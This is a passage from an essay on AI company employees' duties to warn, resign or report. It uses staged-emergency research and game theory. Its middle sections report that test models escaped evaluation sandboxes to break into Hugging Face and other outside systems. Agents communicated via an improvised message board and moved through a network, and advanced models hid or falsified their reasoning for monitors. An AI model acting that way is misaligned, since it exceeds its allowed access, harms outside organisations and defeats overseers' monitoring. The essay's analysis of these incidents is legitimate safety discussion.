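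In the model, speaking out while employed can make staying the better choice for an employee. At *r* = 0.6, staying was worth 0.1 and leaving 0.2. If a public statement from inside has a 1.5 percent chance of removing the same hazard as a resignation would, staying and speaking is worth 0.25. But if the statement annoys her managers enough to cut her chance of inside influence from 10 to 8 percent, the total falls to 0.15, and she should leave.

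Employees can reduce that risk by speaking together, as they did in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July. The letter warned that automated AI research could move faster than people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

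News reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. It had 1,134 names on the first day, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. First-day figures reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

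Getting so many signatures required mild wording. The statement asks for the *ability* to slow down, and takes no position on whether to slow down now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained about its opening, which says that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately. Zvi shares some of this frustration but thinks fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

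The statement is also weak evidence that employees can say things their employers dislike, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day did so anonymously. If almost a quarter of them hid their names on a letter that Anthropic's chief executive had signed, signing a statement against a company must feel much riskier. But some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and that we must coordinate to slow it down if we are to survive.

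Whether an employee can speak out while staying depends on what her company allows. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only to write about his own work there. He could publish on anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke for himself. An employee who needs approval for every public statement is in a worse position. If she is known for caring about safety, the public may take her presence at the company as a sign that things are under control, and she can't correct them without its permission.

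### Pay, friends and status

An employee who decides to stay has usually judged her own influence, and she has a personal stake in the answer. At *r* = 0.8 in the model, staying is justified only if her chance of success is above 8 percent. If she estimates it at 10 percent, she can justify staying and keep her salary, her shares and her friends at work.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares when he might one day have to judge whether further training was safe. Another said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would accept the shares for now, because the money could fund donations and would give him security, freedom and the means to help his family, but that he would keep the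 question open.

An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected him. He said he didn't notice himself thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He suspected he was more biased by his social circle, his stable high-status job and the pleasure of having inside information. Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there.

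That seems right, but the employee's point about friends is more worrying for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with money. A company can pay its safety staff in cash, but it can't easily stop them from spending ten hours a day with people who believe the company is the responsible one.

People outside the companies have biases too. A campaigner who has warned about AI for years would lose friends and standing if she changed her mind. Owning shares can occasionally help an employee argue for a delay, because colleagues may find her more persuasive if the delay would cost her money as well than if she owned no shares.

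None of this shows that staying is wrong, since an argument can be sound even when the people making it profit from it. But an insider's confidence in her own influence should count for little without evidence that an outsider would accept. She has only weak evidence if she can say that her manager takes her concerns seriously, and much better evidence if the company postponed a release after her report.

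### Deciding in advance when to leave

Someone who expects her judgement to drift can make some decisions before it does. Carlsmith, for example, had published his views on AI risk before joining Anthropic, so that he and others could see whether they changed. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or the shares lost their value. He also wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if working there stopped him from doing the public writing he wanted to do.

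An employee's savings help protect her judgement. They also give her managers more reason to listen if they know she can afford to leave, as Hirschman's account would predict.

As a further safeguard, she can ask for cash instead of shares, sell her shares when the company allows it, or promise them to charity. One Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of his shares. A pledge removes much of the personal gain, but someone who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to hope the company does well.

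Carlsmith's stated grounds for leaving are fairly general. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and readers asked him what would show that it had come. One of them quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and had answered a similar question in an interview. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he couldn't "draw a line in the sand" at any particular level of AI capability. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or just make them laugh.

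This is a sensible way for a company to think about pausing, because so many facts matter. It is less suitable for an employee who wants protection from her own bias, since it leaves everything to the judgement that she has reason to distrust. She may do better with cruder conditions that other people can check. Before starting the job, Hanna could have written down that she would leave if:

- the company released a model without a safety test that it had promised to run
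- a year passed in which she couldn't name one decision that had changed because of her
- the company stopped her from saying publicly what she believed about the risk.

She should give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company and will ask her about it every few months, so that she can't quietly rewrite it. She might still have a good reason to stay after something on the list happened, for example if she was about to get proof that the company had skipped other tests. But she would have to explain it to her friend and agree on a date by which she would have the proof or leave.

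## Can employees see the danger well enough to be bound by it?

Hanna's friend could hold her to the first item on her list, because a company either ran a safety test or it didn't. Most of what worries AI employees is harder to pin down. The passer-by at the pond sees a child going under. An AI employee may have seen an odd log file, a run of small mistakes, or nothing except how quickly the models are improving. What she knows may be any of these:

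- A specific breach or concealed incident: the company broke a rule or a promise, or something went wrong and the company hid it.
- A pattern of weak safeguards: staff leave alerts unanswered, or read test records weeks late, though no single lapse need break a rule.
- A forecast of catastrophe: she believes that later models will escape human control, or that someone will use them to kill on a vast scale.

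An employee can be almost certain of a breach and fairly confident of a pattern, but a forecast is a judgement about something that has never happened. Her duty to speak out or resign is probably not equally strong in all three cases.

### What people saw in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies' security teams made contact.

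According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic or the contractor noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

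Employees don't automatically see what outsiders miss. Anthropic's staff had the records for months before anyone read them closely enough. At OpenAI, some people did see part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August. About a month before the first formal alert, an internal team saw AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Those on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

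Outsiders can find problems too. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. But outsiders see only part of what goes on. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of troubling behaviour by models, many of which were not yet public.

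That total may be less alarming than it sounds. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic made one set impossible to solve without escaping the test environment, and its model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. An employee with access to the records could find out how many of the tens of thousands of incidents were serious, but a newspaper reader can't.

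### From a breach to a pattern

Suppose an engineer learns that her company's model broke into a hospital's network during a test, and that her managers have decided not to tell the hospital. (OpenAI and Anthropic both say they contacted the organisations affected.) Her duty is about as strong as Hanna's. The hospital can't protect its patients' records from a break-in it doesn't know about, and the logs would quickly establish what happened. They would meet even De George's demand for documents that convince an impartial observer. Her duty doesn't depend on her views about superintelligence, since a colleague who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would have the same duty.

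Someone who had noticed the message board at OpenAI in May was in a much weaker position. She had no reason to think anyone was hiding anything, and she couldn't have known an intrusion would follow, so calling a newspaper would have been absurd. Her duty was to make sure somebody with the power to stop the test understood what she had seen, and to ask again if nothing changed.

Weak safeguards are hard to see because the evidence is often scattered. One team notices something strange, another gets an alert a month later, and each event looks minor to the people dealing with it. An employee who suspects a pattern should start recording the date of each event. An investigator can check a record of five alerts in six months that nobody followed up. Once she has that record and her managers have dismissed it, her duty to report comes close to Hanna's.

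She also needs a standard to judge the list against, because every company that monitors its systems ignores some alarms, most of which are false. The best standard is the company's own written policy. If the company promised a review within a day and the reviews took three weeks, she can report a broken promise. If there is no policy, her complaint may only be that she would accept less risk than her managers do. De George thought engineers in that position should usually let management decide.

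### Doubts about models that outsiders haven't seen

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

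People who talk to a reporter about their fears are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the article doesn't count how many employees hold each view. It also mixes observations with predictions. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote out a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Colleagues observed this in tests, and a regulator could ask to see the transcripts. The employees' fear that executives would put profits ahead of safety is a prediction.

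The companies disputed that prediction. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time for more security. Employees will be among the first to know whether the companies keep these promises.

Mills reports that some insiders would keep the strongest models for internal use only. This might prevent some misuse, but it would also give employees more responsibility. Independent researchers can at least experiment with a model once it is on sale. If a company never releases it, its staff may be the only people able to notice that something is wrong. In the terms of the Kew Gardens principle, they would be even closer to the danger than they are now, and fewer other people could step in if they failed to act.

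### What researchers forecast

Researchers who have seen much of the same evidence give very different odds of catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is far from the highest. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects others. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high".

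Others give no number. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. By contrast, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that some serious researchers think the risk is effectively zero. It adds that personal probabilities of unprecedented events aren't measurements.

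Surveys also include people who don't make headlines. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts from industry, universities, government and elsewhere about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. A cyberattack that ruined several banks but killed nobody would count, so these figures can't confirm Hubinger's.

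In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This result shows what they want, rather than how likely they think a disaster is.

The best-known survey figures on extinction itself are older. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their results replaced those of a 2022 survey, which people still quote. The median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar, or 10 percent on one version of the question, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group behind both surveys. Critics think the questions led people towards gloomy answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part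 because of how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high.

An employee's forecast of the danger may be no better than anyone else's. She could ask how much of it comes from things she has seen at work that outsiders haven't. If she would give the same odds after reading only published papers, her job has added nothing to the forecast, and she has no special duty to announce it. If she doubled her estimate after watching an unreleased model deceive its testers, she mainly owes other people an account of what the model did. They would learn far more from that than from her new estimate.

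### Coxon's missing specifics

Coxon's posts contained little beyond the forecast. They didn't name a project to shut down or a law that would help, and they included no emails showing managers ignoring a warning. Forlini complained that the posts were vague and offered no proof, and quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that frightened politicians would make "terrible policy".

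This criticism treats two claims as one. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The accusation needs evidence of what the companies did, but the warning doesn't, because it could be true even if nobody had misbehaved. A volcanologist who warns a town that a mountain may erupt doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing, though residents will want to know her reasons, how confident she is and whether she has been right before.

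Coxon's accusation looks weak by this test, since he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. It rests mostly on the race itself. As The Next Web reconstructs the argument, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake, and said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. People can judge that last claim without inside information.

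His warning is harder to assess than a volcanologist's, because she can publish her seismograph readings and he published nothing comparable. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* concedes that such warnings are impossible to validate, but argues that ignoring them would be reckless because the people giving them can see models that the public can't. Axios reporters had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly frightened. Critics answer that the companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that does very little to explain why someone would give up his shares to issue a warning.

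A forecast can therefore justify a warning without proof of misconduct, but it can hardly oblige anyone to give that warning in public at great personal sacrifice, because listeners cannot tell a well-founded fear from a sincere mistake. Forlini saw one advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers may find it easier to admit their own worries if nobody expects them to provide documents.

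### Lambert's case against talk of extinction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, which anyone can download and run, thinks Coxon was sincere and that many employees of frontier companies share Coxon's views. But in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert argues that they are probably wrong. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he considers it worth debating how likely AI is to cause lesser disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the misuse of biology.

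Lambert mainly argues against recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will build better AI, which will build better AI still, until people can't follow what is happening. He expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". Models are already superhuman at some mathematics and programming, but he thinks they remain poor at intuition and some kinds of creativity, and people still have to decide how to divide up money and computing power. Speeding up one part of research doesn't speed up the slow parts. He grants that the insiders who fear runaway progress were right about AI many times when almost everyone else was wrong, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

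Lambert also thinks that working at these companies distorts people's judgement. He and his friends outside them find that staff, especially at Anthropic, have a "religious energy" about the technology. This is a reason to doubt that the people closest to a danger see it best. An engineer who spends every day with people who expect the end of the world may pick up that belief from them rather than from anything she has seen in her work.

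One reader replied that the Hugging Face intrusion had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. The reader cited outside evaluators who found that the agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds and sometimes hesitated, but very rarely held back. Lambert instead sees agents stubbornly trying to finish a task people had given them, which he considers odd and dangerous but still a problem engineers can solve.

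Yet he thinks the biggest short-term risk could be that the companies don't take safety seriously enough. In his view, they monitor their models too loosely and respond too slowly, and commercial pressure will weaken any caution they show after a scandal. He wants them to share more information so that other scientists can help.

The computer scientist Newport reaches a similar position in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents of the current kind can become superintelligent. He is alarmed instead by a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run unsupervised for days. He says the companies could stop developing these tomorrow and lose almost no revenue.

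This agreement is useful to an employee who can't decide whom to believe about extinction, because she can report weak safeguards without settling that question first. Lambert and Newport dismiss the forecast that frightens Coxon, but they would still want to hear about a test that ran unmonitored for three days.

### Small chances of vast harm

Suppose the passer-by sees a dark shape in the pond and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is a child rather than a log. That chance is high enough that she must still wade in if she would only get muddy. If she would lose a leg, most of us would let her wait until she was surer it was a child. A person can be required to sacrifice less to prevent a harm when it is less likely, and more when it is more serious.

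A forecast can be enough to bind people when the harm it predicts is large enough. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high would still expect eight million. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech said that people in nuclear power or aviation would find risks as high as those in his group's survey intolerable.

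Critics distrust this reasoning. An airline can estimate its risk from decades of flights, but there is no such record for superintelligent AI, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on someone's guess at the risk. The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. A colleague who expects AI to cure cancer can argue that every month of delay means hundreds of thousands of deaths, and that the real duty is to hurry.

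A deeper worry is that a large enough harm can outweigh any doubt. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward tomorrow. Pascal says the mugger almost certainly won't, so the mugger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds that of keeping the wallet. In the same way, someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction seem more urgent than anything else.

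A risk of 10 percent, or even 1 percent, is nothing like the mugger's promise. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Governments and companies can do a great deal about the danger, so even a 1 percent risk gives them a strong reason to act. One engineer's warning has only a tiny chance of changing anything, so at the same level of risk she may have a duty to take only easy steps, such as answering honestly when people ask what she thinks.

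### The unilateralist's curse

A conscientious employee can also do damage by speaking. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe one way this happens in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees. He or she mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

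The curse is that the most mistaken member of a group can decide for everybody. Suppose ten insiders have the same document, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them considers the matter independently and has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong and publishing. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent, although each of them judges correctly nineteen times out of twenty. With a hundred insiders it would be more than 99 percent. Colleagues who talk to one another aren't fully independent, which usually makes the figure lower. If all ten always reached the same verdict, it would stay at 5 percent.

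Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that a person in this position should give weight to other people's restraint. If nine careful colleagues have seen the document and none of them wants to publish, the tenth has probably missed something. Before relying on this, though, an AI employee should ask her colleagues privately why they are silent. They may think publishing would be harmful, or they may just be worried about their shares, and only the first reason is evidence that she is wrong.

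The curse counts most against disclosures that can't be taken back and would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as the files needed to run a powerful model, a reliable way of getting it to help with a weapon, or an unrepaired software flaw. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI reported it to the software's maker. If an employee had posted the technical details first, criminals could have used them.

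This concern applies much less to claims that a company skipped a test or hid a break-in. If such a claim is false, the company can produce its records to rebut it, although some people will still believe it. The concern applies even less to forecasts. Coxon revealed nothing that could help an attacker, and critics were disputing his claims within days. Lorenz would say that public panic is also hard to reverse, which is a reason for anyone making a forecast to state their confidence honestly.

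Reporting to a regulator is less subject to the curse than publishing because somebody else checks the material before it can do harm. Suppose the ten insiders take the document to a regulator who catches nine out of ten mistakes. Each insider's chance of causing harm falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the chance that any of the ten causes harm falls from 40 percent to about 5 percent. If only one insider reports, the regulator can also ask the other nine what they think and demand records that she never saw. If she was wrong, the usual result is a wasted inspection.

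This assumes a regulator that can understand the evidence and keep it confidential. Where there isn't one, an employee can get some of the same protection by first showing the material to an expert independent of the company and asking which details to leave out. A good journalist will also check her story, but can't order the company to open its files.

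## Does the duty shrink when many colleagues know the same thing?

Ten insiders with the same document showing a real danger may also all stay silent because each expects one of the others to report it. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, which makes it too likely that somebody will act on a mistake.

Whether people help less when others could help too is a psychological question, and answering it doesn't settle the moral question of whether they are less obliged to help. Similarly, the speed limit stays the same even though many people drive faster when no police are around.

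### The smoke and the seizure

After the Genovese murder, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies to see who would respond. In one experiment from 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Katja Grace (2021) quotes a summary of the results by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. When students sat alone, 75 percent responded to the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each participant had been as likely to respond as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups.

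Students who stayed in their seats said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Some took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of these students said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

In a second experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student in a separate room to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only his microphone was on, so the student couldn't find out what any other listener was doing.

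| Other listeners the student believed in | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the chance that one listener reports and *n* is the number of listeners. Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but a real victim would have had about the same chance of getting help by the end of the seizure. But he would have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, and none of those who thought four others were listening had.

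The students who failed to report the seizure were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that most were still making up their minds when the experiment ended and had not decided to do nothing.

Both kinds of silence could occur at an AI company. If Hanna and nine colleagues all know that nobody ran the biology test, they are like the students who heard the seizure, because they know what is wrong and each is wondering who will deal with it. A team that watches an AI model do something odd is more like the students in the smoke, because each member has to decide whether anything is wrong and can see that the others look calm. The second situation is more dangerous for the public, because a group in the smoke experiment was less likely to report the smoke than one person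 alone, while in the seizure experiment the extra listeners roughly made up for each person's hesitation.

### Streets and offices

Later research confirmed the effect but found that it varies a lot. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. It was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the risk to the helper was physical, and when the bystanders were not strangers. Colleagues at an AI company know each other, which should help. But a blank field in a test log doesn't look dangerous, and the person who reports it risks her career rather than physical injury.

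Victims in real emergencies can also be much more likely to get help than the experiments suggest. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so somebody usually helped even though most people did nothing. Each extra bystander raised the odds of help by about 10 percent.

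This doesn't refute the earlier experiments. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each person was less likely to help when others were present than when alone. Their definition of helping was also broad enough to include a calming gesture. A street fight is an unusually clear emergency because everyone can see it and can see that others have noticed. The staff of an AI company may each discover a problem separately and never learn who else knows.

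The closest evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. In *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues asked whether employees speak up less when their colleagues have the same information. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, according to *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked. In all three studies, people were less willing to raise a problem with management when they thought others knew about it too.

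People may not report a problem because they assume management has already heard about it. That could explain the survey result, but the experiments make it less likely to be the whole explanation. The result also held after the researchers allowed for whether participants thought speaking up was safe and would make a difference. So a company could protect its staff from retaliation, promise to listen, and still hear nothing about a problem everybody knows about.

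Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially strong where an employee's colleagues get on well with managers, because she can easily imagine one of them mentioning the problem. If they are right, a friendly company where anyone can message the chief executive has particular reason to worry about open secrets. But *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found, in a study of daily experiences at work and an experiment, that seeing a colleague raise an issue could inspire others to raise their own.

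### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can also stay silent without anyone misreading the danger or feeling embarrassed. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) shows this with a simple game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everybody, but each person would rather someone else did it.

Suppose *N* employees know about a danger. If at least one of them speaks, each gains *b*. Anyone who speaks also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do.

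An employee who speaks ends up with *b* − *c*, whatever her colleagues do. If she keeps quiet, she gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 all keep quiet too. Let *q* be the chance that any one employee stays silent. Silence is then worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) to her on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone behaves alike and nobody could do better by changing, speaking and silence must be worth the same:

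*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

Solving this gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), the result that Diekmann (1993) restates in a later paper. The chance that all *N* employees stay silent is *q*^*N*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If speaking costs a fifth of what each person would gain, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
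|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Once ten people know, the chance that everyone stays silent hardly rises further, because it can never exceed *c*/*b*. Reducing what an employee loses by speaking would help much more than keeping the secret to a smaller group. If *c* fell to a twentieth of *b*, ten people would all stay silent less than 4 percent of the time.

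These figures depend on the game's assumption that employees care only about their own gain, which is often false inside a company. If each of the ten counted her colleagues' gains as equal to her own, the benefit would be ten times as large, and the chance that all of them stay silent would drop to about 1 percent. If she also counted everyone outside the company whom the danger threatens, the chance would be close to zero. The 17 percent is therefore a prediction of how self-interested people would act, not a measure of what they owe to others.

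Employees can also talk to each other. Diekmann notes that the game has *N* other equilibria, each with a different person volunteering while the rest don't. Groups usually can't reach these without coordinating, but ten people in the same building can agree on which of them will go to the regulator. A company can also decide this in advance by making reporting dangers part of someone's job.

If colleagues don't talk to each other but can see whether anyone has spoken out, each may wait for someone else to go first. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version in which each player decides how long to wait for another to act, while the delay harms them all. With two weeks until the release, Hanna and her colleagues could each sensibly decide to wait a few more days, and keep doing so until the model was out.

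An anonymous hotline may not solve the problem, even if the company takes ten tips and asks only one person to come forward. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups fail more often in the game even when only one of the volunteers has to act, because each person can still hope that somebody else will offer.

In the game, it is also enough for one person to speak. That is true of Hanna's test logs if a regulator will read them, but it is plainly false of the race between AI companies. When a warning works only if many people give it, an employee may stay silent because she expects too few to join her, rather than because she expects someone else to speak. Speaking may also become less risky as others join in, because a company can punish one critic more easily than fifty. If the risk falls fast enough, a larger group may be more likely to act than a small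 one.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially safe to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He said an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

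Yudkowsky thought people who worry about advanced AI are like the students in the smoke. They try to look calm, see that everyone else looks calm, and conclude that it can't be time to act yet. They seem to be waiting for some development that will make it respectable to be afraid. He expected no such development before it was too late, so people would have to act without one.

Grace agrees with about half of this but thinks he is wrong about alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added, a participant surrounded by unconcerned actors still didn't leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved readily once a person in a safety vest told them to go. She thinks alarms work in several ways, none of them very reliably. They wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories they signal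 that an authority expects everyone outside. They also let people give a reason for leaving other than their own fear.

She argues that groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried depending on what they find. If somebody leaves the building, leaving becomes a little less embarrassing for the next person. She gives the example of genetic engineering, where a few scientists began worrying about certain experiments. Others opposed those scientists until the end, but the concern still led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, without any single event persuading everyone.

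Events in 2026 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. The July letter came first, then Coxon's resignation, then his colleagues' public support, and each step probably made the next one easier. But this doesn't show that the process is fast enough, and Grace concedes that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

She also doubts that the smoke experiment proves that groups are too relaxed. The smoke was harmless, so the students who ignored it were right about the danger, and perhaps people on their own worry too much. This is a fair point about the experiment, but a student who ignores a real fire may die, while checking on harmless smoke only takes a few minutes. An employee who is unsure what her team has just seen should therefore be willing to ask, even if she looks silly.

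Yudkowsky would tell such an employee not to wait for permission to be afraid. Grace would tell her that the lack of an alarm is no reason to panic either, and that she should judge the evidence while keeping in mind that people feel pressure to seem calm. The employee could do this by writing down how worried she is before she finds out what her colleagues think.

Grace also observes that people can write cautious rules long before an emergency without looking scared. If a company's rules block any release that is missing a safety test, an employee who notices that a test is missing can point to the rule without having to say she is frightened.

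### Full duties, fair shares and groups

Suppose nine of Hanna's colleagues have read the same logs and none has told the regulator. Philosophers disagree about how this affects her duty.

On the strictest view, if ten colleagues know of a danger, each has the whole duty until someone acts. If ten adults watch a child drown in a pond, the presence of the other nine excuses none of them, and each bears more than a tenth of the blame. Singer is naturally read this way, because he denied that other people's inaction makes anyone less obliged to help.

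The duty ends once somebody has dealt with the danger, so the view need not demand ten reports where one would do. But Hanna has to *know* that somebody has, and each of the students listening to the seizure could have assumed it wrongly. She should first ask the other nine. If one of them has sent the logs, she need only offer to confirm them. If she can't find out, she should send them herself, because a duplicate report takes only a few minutes of an official's time, while the release would go ahead if all ten wrongly assumed that someone else had reported it.

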